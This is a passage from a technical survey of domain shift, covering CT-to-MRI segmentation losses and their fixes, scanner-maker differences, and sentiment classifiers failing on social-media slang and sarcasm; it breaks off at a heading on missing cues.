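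On CT scans of the heart, a network trained on CT had a mean Dice score of 90.9%, while the same kind of network trained on MRI scored 17.2%. On MRI scans, the network trained on MRI scored 83.6% and the one trained on CT scored 15.7%. The loss varied by structure. On CT, the network trained on MRI scored 28.4% for the aorta but 4.0% for the blood in the left ventricle.

Four scans is a small test set, but other papers tested networks on the same collection. *Unsupervised Cross-Modality Domain Adaptation of ConvNets for Biomedical Image Segmentations* (Dou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2018) reported a mean of 14.3% from MRI to CT, and Han and colleagues reported 18.9%. *Reducing Domain Gap in Frequency and Spatial domain for Cross-modality Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used a different kind of network and reported 46.0%. Every test showed a large loss, but its size depended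 heavily on the network and the processing around it.

Scores also fall for other parts of the body. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with the liver, kidneys and spleen. Yang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Disentangled Representations*, outlined only the liver. Molinier, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence to Segment Them All*, worked on the spine with nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system. All scores in the table are mean Dice scores in per cent.

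| Body part | Study | Trained on → tested on | Without adaptation | Trained on the target modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Chen and colleagues | MRI → CT | 17.2 | 90.9 |
| Heart | Chen and colleagues | CT → MRI | 15.7 | 83.6 |
| Heart | Liu and colleagues | MRI → CT | 46.0 | 91.6 |
| Abdominal organs | Chen and colleagues | MRI → CT | 58.2 | 88.7 |
| Abdominal organs | Chen and colleagues | CT → MRI | 57.7 | 87.3 |
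| Liver | Yang and colleagues | CT → MRI | 26 | 87 |
| Spine | Molinier and colleagues | MRI → CT | 17 | 91 |
| Spine | Molinier and colleagues | CT → MRI | 15 | 91 |

The spine scores come from one collection with both CT and MRI scans, so differences between two hospitals' patients probably don't explain them. In *T-Gated Adapter* (2026), a network trained on 30 abdominal CT volumes scored 22.4% on MRI scans, even with values rescaled to a comparable range. A network built on CLIP, a model pretrained on broad data, scored 36.6%.

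### Why the heart lost more than the abdomen

Chen and colleagues suggest that the parts of the heart are harder to locate than abdominal organs, and that their heart scans varied more in quality. The liver, for example, is large and sits in a predictable place. But on some MRI scans the left atrium barely differs from the tissue around it, and on CT the left ventricle and its muscle can have little contrast with their surroundings.

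Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because the heart task was at least as easy as the abdominal one when the network had suitable training data. When trained on CT, the network scored 90.9% on the heart and 88.7% on the abdomen. After training on MRI, however, its heart score was 41 points lower than its abdominal score.

The type of MRI scan may be part of the explanation. The abdominal MRI scans were T2-weighted and used a technique that darkens fat, so the organs looked brighter than the fat around them, as they do on CT. This would fit Häntze and colleagues' finding that a CT network did better on unprocessed T2-weighted scans than on T1-weighted ones. It would also help explain why the liver score fell to 26% in Yang and colleagues' test, compared with 48.9% in Chen and colleagues' test from CT to MRI. Yang and colleagues used the pre-contrast scans from a type of series that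 is usually T1-weighted. No study in the table varied the organ while holding the type of MRI scan fixed, so we can't separate the effect of the organ from that of the scan type.

The measure also affects the scores, because the muscle around the left ventricle is a thin wall, and small errors in thin regions lower the Dice score sharply.

### Repairs that change the images or the features

If changing one property of the images restores much of the accuracy, that property probably contributed to the loss. Liu and colleagues tried one of the simplest changes, histogram matching. It replaces each grey value with the value at the same rank in the other modality, so a pixel brighter than 30% of an MRI image gets the value brighter than 30% of a CT image. They applied this to the labelled training images and trained a network on the result.

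Histogram matching alone raised the heart score from 46.0% to 83.7%, not far below the 91.6% of a network trained on CT. It raised the abdominal score from 53.3% to 88.6% when going from CT to MRI. Histogram matching never swaps light and dark, so much of the loss in these tests must have come from the spacing of grey values rather than from reversed contrast. This is consistent with Thaler and colleagues' example, in which the left ventricle stands out from the muscle in both modalities. The right ventricle, whose relative brightness changes, was not among the four structures tested.

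Image translation is more flexible. In Chen and colleagues' version, a generator network redraws labelled MRI images in the style of CT and trains against a discriminator network, which learns to tell the results from real CT images. A third network converts the redrawn image back, and training penalises any difference from the original, which makes the generator less likely to move or remove organs. The outlines drawn on the MRI image then serve as labels for its CT-style copy, and the segmentation network trains on these pairs, so no one has to label a CT scan. This step raised the heart score on CT from 17.2% to 58.0%.

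Chen and colleagues then added feature alignment, a form of domain-adversarial training. One set of discriminators classified each predicted outline as coming from a redrawn image or a real CT scan. The two would be easy to distinguish if the network drew well-formed ventricles on redrawn images but scattered fragments on real ones. Training the network against these discriminators raised the score to 67.7%. Adding another discriminator, which compared MRI-style images rebuilt from the features of redrawn images and real scans, raised it to 74.1%.

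The complete system reached 63.4% from CT to MRI. On abdominal scans, it came within five points of a network trained on the target modality in one direction and within two in the other. The order of these steps doesn't show how much of the loss each cause accounts for, because feature alignment corrected whatever the translation had left over, which could include flaws in the translated images themselves. Liu and colleagues' much simpler histogram matching also gave a better heart score than the complete system, though with a different segmentation network.

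Zhao and colleagues' warning about invariant features applies here, since matching two distributions can pair the wrong parts of them. These tests were favourable because all the scans showed the same few organs in similar positions, so a network that drew similar outlines in both domains was probably drawing correct ones. That would be less likely if one hospital's patients had large tumours or missing organs and the other's did not.

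Translation can also fail when the target images vary. Yang and colleagues compared it with a method that splits each image into "content", meant to hold the anatomy, and "style", meant for the look of the modality. They trained a network to find the liver in the content of CT images and tested it on the content of MRI images. On a single type of MRI scan, translation scored 72% and their method 81%. When the target included scans taken before and after a contrast agent was injected, translation fell to 52% and their method to 74%. They argue that translation learns to pair each CT image with one MRI version, although many are possible.

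They also trained one network on labelled content images from both modalities. It scored 91% on CT and 89% on MRI, slightly better than a network trained on MRI alone. This suggests that $\lambda$, the error of the best shared model in the Ben-David bound, is small for this task. A network trained on CT fails on MRI even though the labels are compatible.

Dou and colleagues hypothesized that CT and MRI differ mainly in low-level properties such as grey values, while organ shapes stay the same. They froze the later layers of a network trained on MRI and retrained only the earlier ones on unlabelled CT scans, using a discriminator to match the features of the two scan types. Retraining the first 21 layers raised the mean score from 14.3% to 57.7%, compared with about 47% for the first 13 layers and about 50% for the first 31. The later layers were evidently of some use on CT without retraining.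 But the problem was not confined to the start of the network, since 21 layers go well beyond simple edge filters.

### Training on random contrast

Another fix, which requires no target images, is to train the network on images that each have a different contrast. Brightness then no longer reliably identifies the organ, so the network has to rely more on shape and position.

*SynthSeg* (2021) introduced a way to do this for brain scans. Training starts from label maps, which record the tissue at each point but contain no scan. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022), which uses a similar procedure, describes the steps. For each tissue, the software picks a random average brightness and a random amount of variation, then fills the region with values that fit them. It adds uneven shading and simulates a lower-resolution scan. The next batch gets new random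 values, so fluid may be black in one image and white in another. Many of the images look unlike any real scan.

Tests of *SynthSeg* covered 5,000 scans from eight datasets, with six modalities and ten resolutions, and it needed no retraining for any of them. It was almost as accurate as networks tested on the type of scan they had trained on. It also transferred well between modalities on heart scans. Because the network never trained on a realistic version of any contrast, these results support the idea that dependence on a particular contrast causes much of the failure.

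Molinier and colleagues tested several such changes by training nnU-Net on one kind of spine scan and adding one change at a time to the standard variations it applies to training images. The MRI scans in this comparison are "in-phase" images, in which the signals of water and fat add up.

| Added to the training images | MRI → CT | CT → MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Smooth uneven shading | 41 | 23 |
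| Inverted brightness | 60 | 31 |
| Edge filter | 62 | 25 |
| Random filters over the whole image | 75 | 68 |
| Separate brightness changes for each labelled region | 80 | 57 |
| All eight new changes | 83 | 77 |

The benefit of inversion again suggests that reversed contrast is part of the problem. But adding uneven shading during training also raised the score on CT from 17% to 41%, even though this shading doesn't reverse contrast and is typical of MRI but uncommon on CT. It probably helped because it made exact grey values less dependable, so the network relied on them less. Changing each region separately worked best from MRI to CT, which is consistent with the relative brightness of tissues being a large part of the problem.

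Some pairs of scans needed several changes at once. A network trained on CT and tested on "water" images, which leave out the signal from fat, scored 5% at first. No single change raised its score above 27%, but all of them together raised it to 71%. Scores on the type of scan used for training hardly moved. Spine networks trained on CT still did worse on MRI than those trained on MRI, but some of the difference may come from the labels. The spinal canal is not directly visible on CT, so annotators have to infer its edges.

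Thaler and colleagues combine random filters with a separate change for each organ. In the first version, these changes made the organs' borders so sharp that the network could find them from the alteration itself, so the researchers blended neighbouring regions. Before the trained network processes a scan from another modality, the software matches the scan's histogram to the training data.

On the two abdominal collections that Chen and colleagues used, this method scored 89.5% from CT to MRI and 87.6% from MRI to CT, without training on any scans from the target modality. Chen and colleagues' networks that were trained on the target modality had close scores (87.3% and 88.7%), although the test scans were not identical. The method needs labels for each organ in the training scans and a landmark to centre each image.

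The training collection also mattered. On one set of 295 CT scans, a network trained on 14 MRI scans from one collection scored 85.6%, and a network trained on 39 from another scored 92.4%. For large abdominal organs, a change from CT to MRI no longer has to cause a large drop in score. These results are for outlining normal anatomy, so we can't infer from them whether the same methods work for detecting disease, where unusual brightness can be the sign a radiologist looks for.

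### Scanners from different makers

Images can also differ within the same modality. Guo and colleagues split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained networks on images from one manufacturer and tested them on images from both, repeating every experiment ten times. The networks performed diagnostic tasks, such as deciding whether a slice contains a tumour, and their performance was measured by AUC.

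Models performed worse on the other manufacturer's images in eleven of fourteen comparisons. The mean change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute this order to how standardised each type of imaging is. CT settings vary less between scanners, whereas MRI operators can change the repetition time, echo time and other settings that directly alter the contrast between tissues.

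The physics makes this explanation plausible, but the averages are weak evidence for it. The MRI figure comes from four comparisons:

| Task | Trained on | AUC, same maker | AUC, other maker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| Prostate tumour | Other makers | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
| Breast cancer stage | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
| Breast cancer stage | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |

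The prostate network trained on Siemens scans fell to chance on the other scans, and this result accounts for most of the average MRI change. Without it, the mean change for MRI would be −0.034, close to the figure for CT and smaller than the one for X-ray. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset, with changes of −0.018 in one direction and −0.116 in the other. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

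Grouping scans by scanner maker can also group them by hospital. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so the Siemens group may also have differed from the rest in its patients, protocols or markings that identify a hospital. Guo and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training images, but this did not help on the other maker's scans. Such noise doesn't change the average brightness of each tissue, so it would do little to correct for a difference in contrast.

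## How the wording of product reviews differs from social media, slang included

Product reviews and social media posts differ in which words people use and what they mean by them, whereas CT and MRI scans differ in the physics that produces the images. A post may contain words that appear in no review, or familiar words with a new meaning, and it is often so short that a model has little other text to rely on.

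### Words missing from the training data

The simplest text classifiers treat a text as a bag of words. They count how often each word occurs, ignoring word order, then multiply each count by a weight learned in training and add up the results to get a score. A word that never occurred in the training reviews has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score.

Merriam-Webster's *Skibidi, Mog & More* (2025) explains the slang word "skibidi", which comes from an absurdist YouTube show about evil toilets. People mostly use it as deliberate gibberish, so a model trained on product reviews can ignore it with little harm. But if the model ignores "bussin" (delicious) in "Those potato chips are bussin", it misses the whole opinion.

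*Potential and Limitations of Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (von Grünigen, Weilenmann and colleagues, 2017) measured how many words in tweets and reviews were missing from sets of word embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, learned so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings learned from Wikipedia lacked 27% and 30% of the vocabulary of two tweet collections, and 21% to 22% of the vocabulary of three review collections. Embeddings learned from a much larger set of news articles lacked less than 4% of the words in any collection. A large enough set of other text will therefore cover most words in tweets.

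### How a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word

Modern language models can represent almost any word because a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token, and rare ones stay in pieces.

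The tokenizer of BERT, an influential pretrained model from 2018, splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of what remains. If the vocabulary contains "ski", "bid" and "i" but no longer pieces that match, "skibidi" becomes "ski" + "bid" + "i". Each piece has an embedding shaped by other words that contained it, which are unrelated to "skibidi". If the training text included "skibidi" often enough, later layers can learn what the three pieces mean together. For a word coined after training, the model can use only the pieces and the rest of the sentence.

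Splitting words into tokens can also hide a pun. In the Reddit comment "What a brave potatriot", the last word combines "potato" and "patriot". A tokenizer whose vocabulary has "pot", "at" and "riot" but nothing longer that matches would split it into those three tokens, losing both words. Stretched spellings can cause a similar problem. "Good" is one token in most vocabularies, but "gooooood" is probably several, and the model needs other examples of stretched words to connect the two.

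### Familiar words with a different meaning

When a word gains a new meaning, the tokenizer still encodes it the same way. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives "sick" and "fire" as examples of words that can shift from negative to positive. "Mid", now slang for mediocre, was a neutral part of "mid-size" and "mid-range" in older product reviews. A bag-of-words classifier has one weight per word, which reflects the word's usual meaning in the training data. A pretrained model also starts with one embedding per token, but its layers adjust that embedding based on the neighbouring words. If the older meaning dominated the training text, the context has to be clear enough to override it.

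Slang words can have other meanings, so finding one in a text doesn't prove that the writer is using slang. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched entries from Urban Dictionary, a user-written dictionary of slang, for 118 terms used in queer communities. They found 3,184 sentences and discarded 1,833 (58%) because the term had an unrelated meaning. "Bear", "tea" and "drag" were typical cases.

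A word's polarity can also depend on the product, even without slang. "Quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but a complaint about a loudspeaker. A bag-of-words classifier trained on dishwasher reviews would learn a positive weight for "quiet" and apply it to loudspeaker reviews too. If the text mentions the product, a model that takes the other words into account can be right in both domains; otherwise, the difference is a concept shift.

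### Short posts, hashtags and emoji

A longer text is more likely to contain a word that a classifier can use. Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018), in *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, counted an average of 76 features per text in Amazon reviews and 17 in tweets. If 5% of features were words with the same clear polarity in both domains, and they occurred independently, an average-length review would have a 98% chance of containing at least one, and an average-length tweet would have a 58% chance.

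Short texts also have the advantage of leaving less room for mixed opinions. Mejova and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crossing Media Streams with Sentiment*, had crowd workers label blog posts and tweets on the same topics. Among the on-topic texts, 12% of blog posts and 5% of tweets expressed mixed opinions. The workers also agreed more often on whether a tweet was positive or negative than on whether a blog post was.

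Some of the missing evidence is lost before the classifier runs, because developers often clean the text first. A common step is to delete every character that isn't a letter, as Rizgelytė (2026) did for tweets and four kinds of review in *Sentiment Analysis*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University. This step deletes emoji and turns "#neveragain" into the single word "neveragain", which is unlikely to occur in a review. A post that consists of "new update" and an angry face becomes "new update". Von Grünigen and colleagues instead used the smiley in each of 100 million tweets as the tweet's label, which gave them a training set without any annotators.

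### One post through two classifiers

Take the post "this album is sick, not one mid track", which is praise. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier trained on older reviews has these weights:

| this | album | is | sick | not | one | mid | track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | no weight | +0.1 |

"Sick" is strongly negative because reviewers wrote that a product made them sick or that they were sick of waiting. "Not" is negative because it appears in more complaints than compliments. The weights add up to −1.8. The classifier also adds a constant, say +0.9, because most of its training reviews were positive. The total score $s$ is −0.9, and the probability of "positive" is

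$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.9}} \approx 0.29,$$

so the output is "negative". The error has two causes. "Sick" has the wrong sign, and "not" counts against the album even though it applies to "mid".

A pretrained classifier splits a post into tokens and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each. Each layer then adjusts a token's numbers according to the other tokens, so "sick" next to "album" ends up with different numbers from "sick" next to "stomach". If the pretraining text used "sick" as praise often enough, its numbers next to "album" will resemble those for "brilliant" in the same position. The developers then train the model on labelled reviews. Even if none of these reviews uses "sick" as praise, many use "brilliant", and the model can treat "sick" as praise in the same way.

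A model may still misinterpret "mid". If its pretraining text predates the slang, it might interpret "mid track" as a track from the middle of the album. It would probably output "positive" anyway because of "sick". But "The movie was mid", a test sentence in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), has no other word that reveals the opinion. The model would have to use its default label, which is likely to be "positive" after training on mostly positive reviews.

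### From one product category to another

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced the collection that made this problem a standard test. It has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Amazon reviews for each of four categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances). The equal numbers rule out prevalence shift as an explanation for any loss of accuracy between categories.

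Barnes and colleagues later ran a plain bag-of-words classifier on all twelve pairs of categories, training it on one category and testing it on the other. It was right about 82% of the time between electronics and kitchen appliances, in either direction, and about 75% of the time between books and DVDs. It averaged 70% over the other eight pairs, compared with 50% for chance. The site, rating system and balance of labels were the same throughout, so the differences must come mostly from what people write about different products.

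Blitzer and colleagues' remedy uses pivots, words such as "good" and "terrible" that have the same polarity in both categories. For each pivot, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the pivot appears in a review from the review's other words. The training needed no sentiment labels, so they could use thousands of unlabelled reviews from both categories. Because "well-written" predicts "good" in book reviews and "reliable" predicts it in electronics reviews, the method gives the two words similar representations. A sentiment classifier that learned from book reviews that "well-written" is positive will therefore treat "reliable" as positive too.

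Barnes and colleagues tested a neural version of this method on the Amazon pairs, where it raised average accuracy from 73% to 78%. They then trained on each product category and tested on two collections of tweets, leaving out the neutral ones. The plain classifier had an average F1 of 59.0% across the two classes, and the pivot method had 59.4%, so it offered almost no benefit on tweets. Another adaptation method that had worked on products scored 50%, because it labelled nearly all tweets positive and missed 86% to 98% of the negative ones.

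Their own method did better, at 65%. It learns separate word embeddings from reviews and tweets, then learns to map both into a shared space and predict sentiment at the same time. This would help if people use words differently on Twitter. Another possible, simpler explanation is that embeddings give the classifier information about every word in a 17-word tweet, whereas the other methods depend on finding particular words.

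### From reviews to tweets

Von Grünigen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, on each of eight text collections and tested it on all of them. Two held tweets and three held reviews. The texts were positive, negative or neutral, and the score is the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative. Averaging their results by type of text gives these percentages:

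| Network trained on | Tested on tweets | Tested on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 71 | 66 |
| Another collection of the same type | 54 | 53 |
| The other type (reviews or tweets) | 40 | 45 |

A network trained on reviews scored 31 points lower on tweets than one trained on tweets from the same collection. But training on one collection of tweets and testing on another also lowered the score by 17 points, more than half as much. The collections differed in topics, years and annotators, so the way people write on Twitter can't explain the whole drop from reviews to tweets. The scores in the top row are also somewhat too high, because the researchers used each collection's own test set to decide when to stop training on that collection.

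Missing words explain little of the loss. One of the review-trained networks used embeddings learned from tweets, and these embeddings covered more than 96% of the vocabulary in both tweet collections. The network still scored 38% and 37% on them. Having an embedding for a word evidently isn't enough if the classifier learned how to use it from reviews.

Reviews were still useful for pretraining networks to classify tweets. Before the final training on tweets, the researchers pretrained some networks on 82 million reviews, with labels taken from the star ratings, and others on the tweets labelled by smileys. On one tweet collection, either kind of pretraining raised the average score from 60% to 69%. Results on the second collection were similar. Much of what a network can learn about sentiment from reviews therefore carries over to tweets, provided that it is also trained on some labelled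 tweets.

### Reviews and Reddit comments in three kinds of English

In *BESSTIE*, a newer test with larger models, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Google Places reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and the United Kingdom. Native speakers labelled the texts for sentiment, and the researchers trained nine language models further on these labels, a step known as fine-tuning. When the training and test texts came from the same source, the models had an average F1 of 0.81 on reviews and 0.75 on Reddit comments. For Indian English, however, they scored 0.64 on reviews and 0.69 on comments, so social media is not always the harder domain.

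The researchers then fine-tuned two models, BERT and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small, on one source and tested them on the other. Both did worse than when the sources matched. The original Mistral model, with no fine-tuning for the task, beat its cross-domain versions in all three kinds of English. It had presumably learned from broad data how people express opinions in many settings, and fine-tuning on a single source made it more dependent on that source.

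Srirag and colleagues found that transfer was usually better from Reddit to reviews than the reverse, and suggest that models may transfer sentiment better from a relatively informal domain. Rizgelytė found nearly the opposite with older types of model. Of the five training sources, tweets gave the worst transfer, while Amazon and Spotify reviews did comparatively well. Reddit comments are longer than tweets, which may partly explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

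The reviews and Reddit comments in *BESSTIE* differ in sentiment and sarcasm as well as wording. About three quarters of the reviews are positive, compared with 12% to 32% of the comments, and the comments are far more often sarcastic. To look for causes of error in the wording, the researchers examined texts that Mistral had misclassified. They counted 28 local colloquial expressions in 70 Australian errors, 33 in 90 Indian ones and 15 in 53 British ones. One example is "Hospo workers", Australian for hospitality workers. However, they did not count such expressions in correctly classified texts, so we don't know whether Mistral is more likely to misclassify colloquial texts.

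### When the topic stays the same

Product reviews and social media posts usually differ in topic as well as style. Mejova and Srinivasan held the topic constant by collecting blog posts, reviews and tweets about the same 37 films, albums, phones, computer games and restaurants. For each source and each of these five categories, they trained one classifier to detect positive texts and another to detect negative ones, then tested every classifier on all three sources.

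In 43 of 60 comparisons, a classifier trained on another source either scored higher than the one trained on the target source or showed no significant difference. On blogs, review-trained classifiers matched or beat blog-trained ones on at least one measure in all ten tasks. These results are evidence that changing platforms doesn't always ruin a classifier. They also suggest that some of the performance loss between platforms in other studies comes from the change of topic.

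The evidence is weaker for the step from reviews to tweets. Classifiers trained on reviews averaged 43% accuracy at detecting positive tweets, compared with 70% for those trained on tweets, and the difference was significant in all five categories. For films, games and music, the review-trained classifiers' accuracy was close to the share of tweets that were positive or mixed, so they were probably labelling almost every tweet positive. They still counted as matching the tweet-trained classifiers on F1, but labelling almost everything positive doesn't lower F1 much when positives are common.

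Some of the other matches reflect small samples. Only 20 of the 731 tweets about music were negative or mixed. The blog-trained classifier correctly identified none of them, for an F1 of zero, while the tweet-trained one had an F1 of 0.33. With so few examples, the difference was not statistically significant, so the comparison counts as a success for the blog-trained classifier.

The loss from reviews to tweets remained when the topics matched, so topic alone does not explain it. This does not show that wording explains the rest, because 45% of the on-topic tweets expressed no sentiment. Every review came with a star rating, so a classifier trained on reviews had no neutral texts to learn from. In the Amazon experiments, a change of topic was enough to lower accuracy even though the platform stayed the same. A shared topic didn't help much in Rizgelytė's work, where transfer between two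 film review sites, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, was weaker than their similarity would suggest.

Deleting topic words does not reliably help either. Rizgelytė removed words specific to one platform or domain before training, and the effects were mixed and generally small. This would make sense if many of those words also express opinions, as "well-written" does.

### How classifiers age

Even on a single platform, wording will change within a few years of a company training its classifier. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi) describes three ways in which young people's slang differs from that of earlier generations. Speakers shorten words drastically, give existing words new senses, and turn words into other parts of speech. Only shortening reliably produces strings that a tokenizer has to break up, since the other two changes leave the spelling as it was.

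How fast word meanings change is hard to measure. Researchers can date a new word by its first appearance, but an old word with a new sense has no such date. For this reason, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) left new senses out of *KoAGE*, a test of language models on Korean neologisms.

How much a classifier's performance drops over time depends on the task. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), BERT was trained once to predict which Stack Exchange questions would attract a lot of engagement, and its AUC fell gradually. A version retrained every three months recovered after each update. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hate speech spanning more than a century, cites several studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on texts from a different period.

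The best direct comparison found that sentiment models lose little performance over time. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested models on five Twitter tasks, with training and test tweets from different periods. Scores fell consistently for hate speech and for tasks that involve recognising names, but not significantly for sentiment or topic. This is probably because most opinions still contain words such as "love" and "terrible", which stay positive or negative, while names and coded insults change with the news. The average score can also hide a large drop on the few tweets that depend on new slang.

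Ushio and Camacho-Collados also continued pretraining the models on unlabelled tweets from the test period, but the models did not adapt better. The Stack Exchange classifier did recover after training on recent labelled examples. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that new text may not help much without new labels.

### Testing language models on recent slang

Large language models have far more slang in their training data than any collection of reviews, but that data also ends at some date. Kim and colleagues compared 21 models on Korean words that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff. They first gave the model a word alone and asked for a definition, then added one sentence in which somebody had used it. Another language model judged the answers, and partly correct ones counted as wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct definitions:

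| Model | Older word, alone | Newer word, alone | Older word, in a sentence | Newer word, in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |

A recent training cutoff only partly helps a model understand new words. Five models examined more closely could define only 13% to 30% of the words that appeared in the year of their cutoff, probably because a new word needs time to spread before it occurs often enough in the training text.

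Context made up for part of this, and a classifier normally gets the word in context. When the proprietary models had to choose which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 83% of the time for words newer than their cutoff. Sentiment analysis may be closer to that task than to writing a definition, since it requires only knowing whether a word is positive or negative. But Kim and colleagues did not test sentiment, and a sentence can show where a word fits without showing whether it is a compliment.

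Denitto and Savoldi's test includes familiar words with a second meaning. They checked 50 definitions per model and condition by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% correctly and Llama 4 Scout 64%, and both tended to give the ordinary meaning of words such as "bear". With an example sentence and a prompt describing the term as queer slang, they defined 100% and 90% correctly. The sentence and the prompt were added together, so their effects can't be separated. A company that classifies posts could supply the sentence, but it usually wouldn't know in advance which words are slang. Memorization may also have raised Claude's score, since a separate check suggested that its training data included many of the example sentences.

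Small models do much worse, at least when they have to produce the slang themselves. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) removed Australian and Indian slang from sentences and asked seven models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to fill the gap. The models restored the exact expression 2% to 4% of the time. When given four options, they chose correctly 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Filling an open gap is a harsh test, because "Wow, I can't believe how much that ticket cost" is as good a sentence as the original with "Far out". In many of the errors the researchers examined, the replacement kept the tone and lost only the regional flavour, which would not matter for sentiment.

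In *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 recent expressions from games, social media and videos popular with people born since 2010. Mehta was 13 at the time. They tested whether GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 could detect harassment hidden in such language, compared the models with parents and human moderators, and reported critical failures of comprehension. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, the unfamiliar phrases included "ate that up", "secure the bag" and "sigma".

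Newer models have probably learned those phrases, which have since appeared in many articles and dictionaries. A score on a fixed list of slang therefore tends to improve with each generation of models, even if they are no better with words that teenagers started using last month. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dating every word and reporting results on the newer ones separately for each model. A company could similarly label a sample of its own recent posts every few months and test its classifier on them.

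## Why sarcasm defeats models trained on literal text

Unlike slang, sarcasm can mislead a sentiment classifier even when every word is familiar and has its usual meaning. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes sarcasm as a form of irony in which the literal and intended meanings differ, often to express contempt. A classifier trained on reviews that are almost all sincere has had little chance to learn to recognize this difference.

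### Positive words about a bad situation

*SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in classifying tweets and includes the example "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday". Annotators marked the word "Thanks" as positive but the whole tweet as negative, presumably because they knew that few people want to work on a Sunday, which the tweet doesn't mention.

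A bag-of-words classifier judges the tweet using only its learned weights. Suppose "thanks" has a weight of +1.6 and the other words have weights near zero, since "schedule" and "Sunday" are about as common in praise as in complaints. With the constant of +0.9 from the earlier example, the score is +2.5, which gives a 92% probability of "positive". Adding more false praise makes the classifier more confident in its error. If the tweet had begun "Thanks, great manager", the sarcasm would have been more obvious to a person, but a weight of +1.5 for "great" would have raised the classifier's probability of "positive" to 98%.

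A pretrained model may have learned from its broader training text that people dislike Sunday shifts, but fine-tuning on reviews does little to teach it to use that knowledge. If 99% of the reviews that thank somebody are sincere, the model can get a low loss by predicting "positive" for all of them with 99% confidence. If only 60% of posts with the same wording were sincere, the model would still be 99% confident but would be wrong 40% of the time. This is a concept shift, because the label depends on a situation that the text leaves out.

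Some sarcastic texts contain both a positive word and a bad situation. In "I like to be reprimanded", an example from *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), "like" clashes with "reprimanded". Oprea and Magdy describe older sarcasm detectors that searched for such clashes, for example a positive verb in a negative context. That approach works on the Sunday tweet only if the detector also has information that Sunday shifts are unwelcome.

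### When reversing the label doesn't work

If sarcasm always meant the opposite of the words, a company could detect it and then swap "positive" and "negative". But sarcasm takes several forms, and swapping the labels suits only some of them. The bet and the tailgating tweet below come from *iSarcasm*, and the laptop tweet from Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*

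| Form | Example | Sentiment of the words | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed meaning | "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" | positive | negative |
| Understatement | "Still made 5 grand will do him for a while" | mildly positive | negative |
| Rhetorical question | "do all your driver's take a course on how to #tailgate!" | neutral | negative |
| Self-mockery | "The control button just fell off my laptop. How symbolic for my life." | negative | negative |

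The understatement is about someone who cashed out a bet for 5,000 when it would have paid 295,000. He did make 5,000, so the literal statement is true and the author did not mean its opposite. The question about tailgating contains no clearly positive or negative word, so a simple classifier gives it the default label. The laptop tweet is negative whether it is read literally or sarcastically. A classifier can label it correctly without detecting the sarcasm, and reversing that label would make it wrong. Other self-mockery does use positive words. One tweet in *iSarcasm* calls staring into the fridge without choosing anything "a cool way to diet".

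Reversal is the most common form of sarcasm, at least on Twitter. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one of their own sarcastic tweets, an explanation of why it was sarcastic, and a plain rewrite. A linguist then sorted the 777 tweets that passed the checks. In 569 of them (73%), the words contradicted the facts. Another 50 were rhetorical questions, 12 were understatements, and the rest were exaggerations or mock agreement.

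Newer models also miss some less obvious forms of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types, and the language models it tested often labelled deadpan, polite and self-deprecating examples as not sarcastic.

### Cues that are missing from the text

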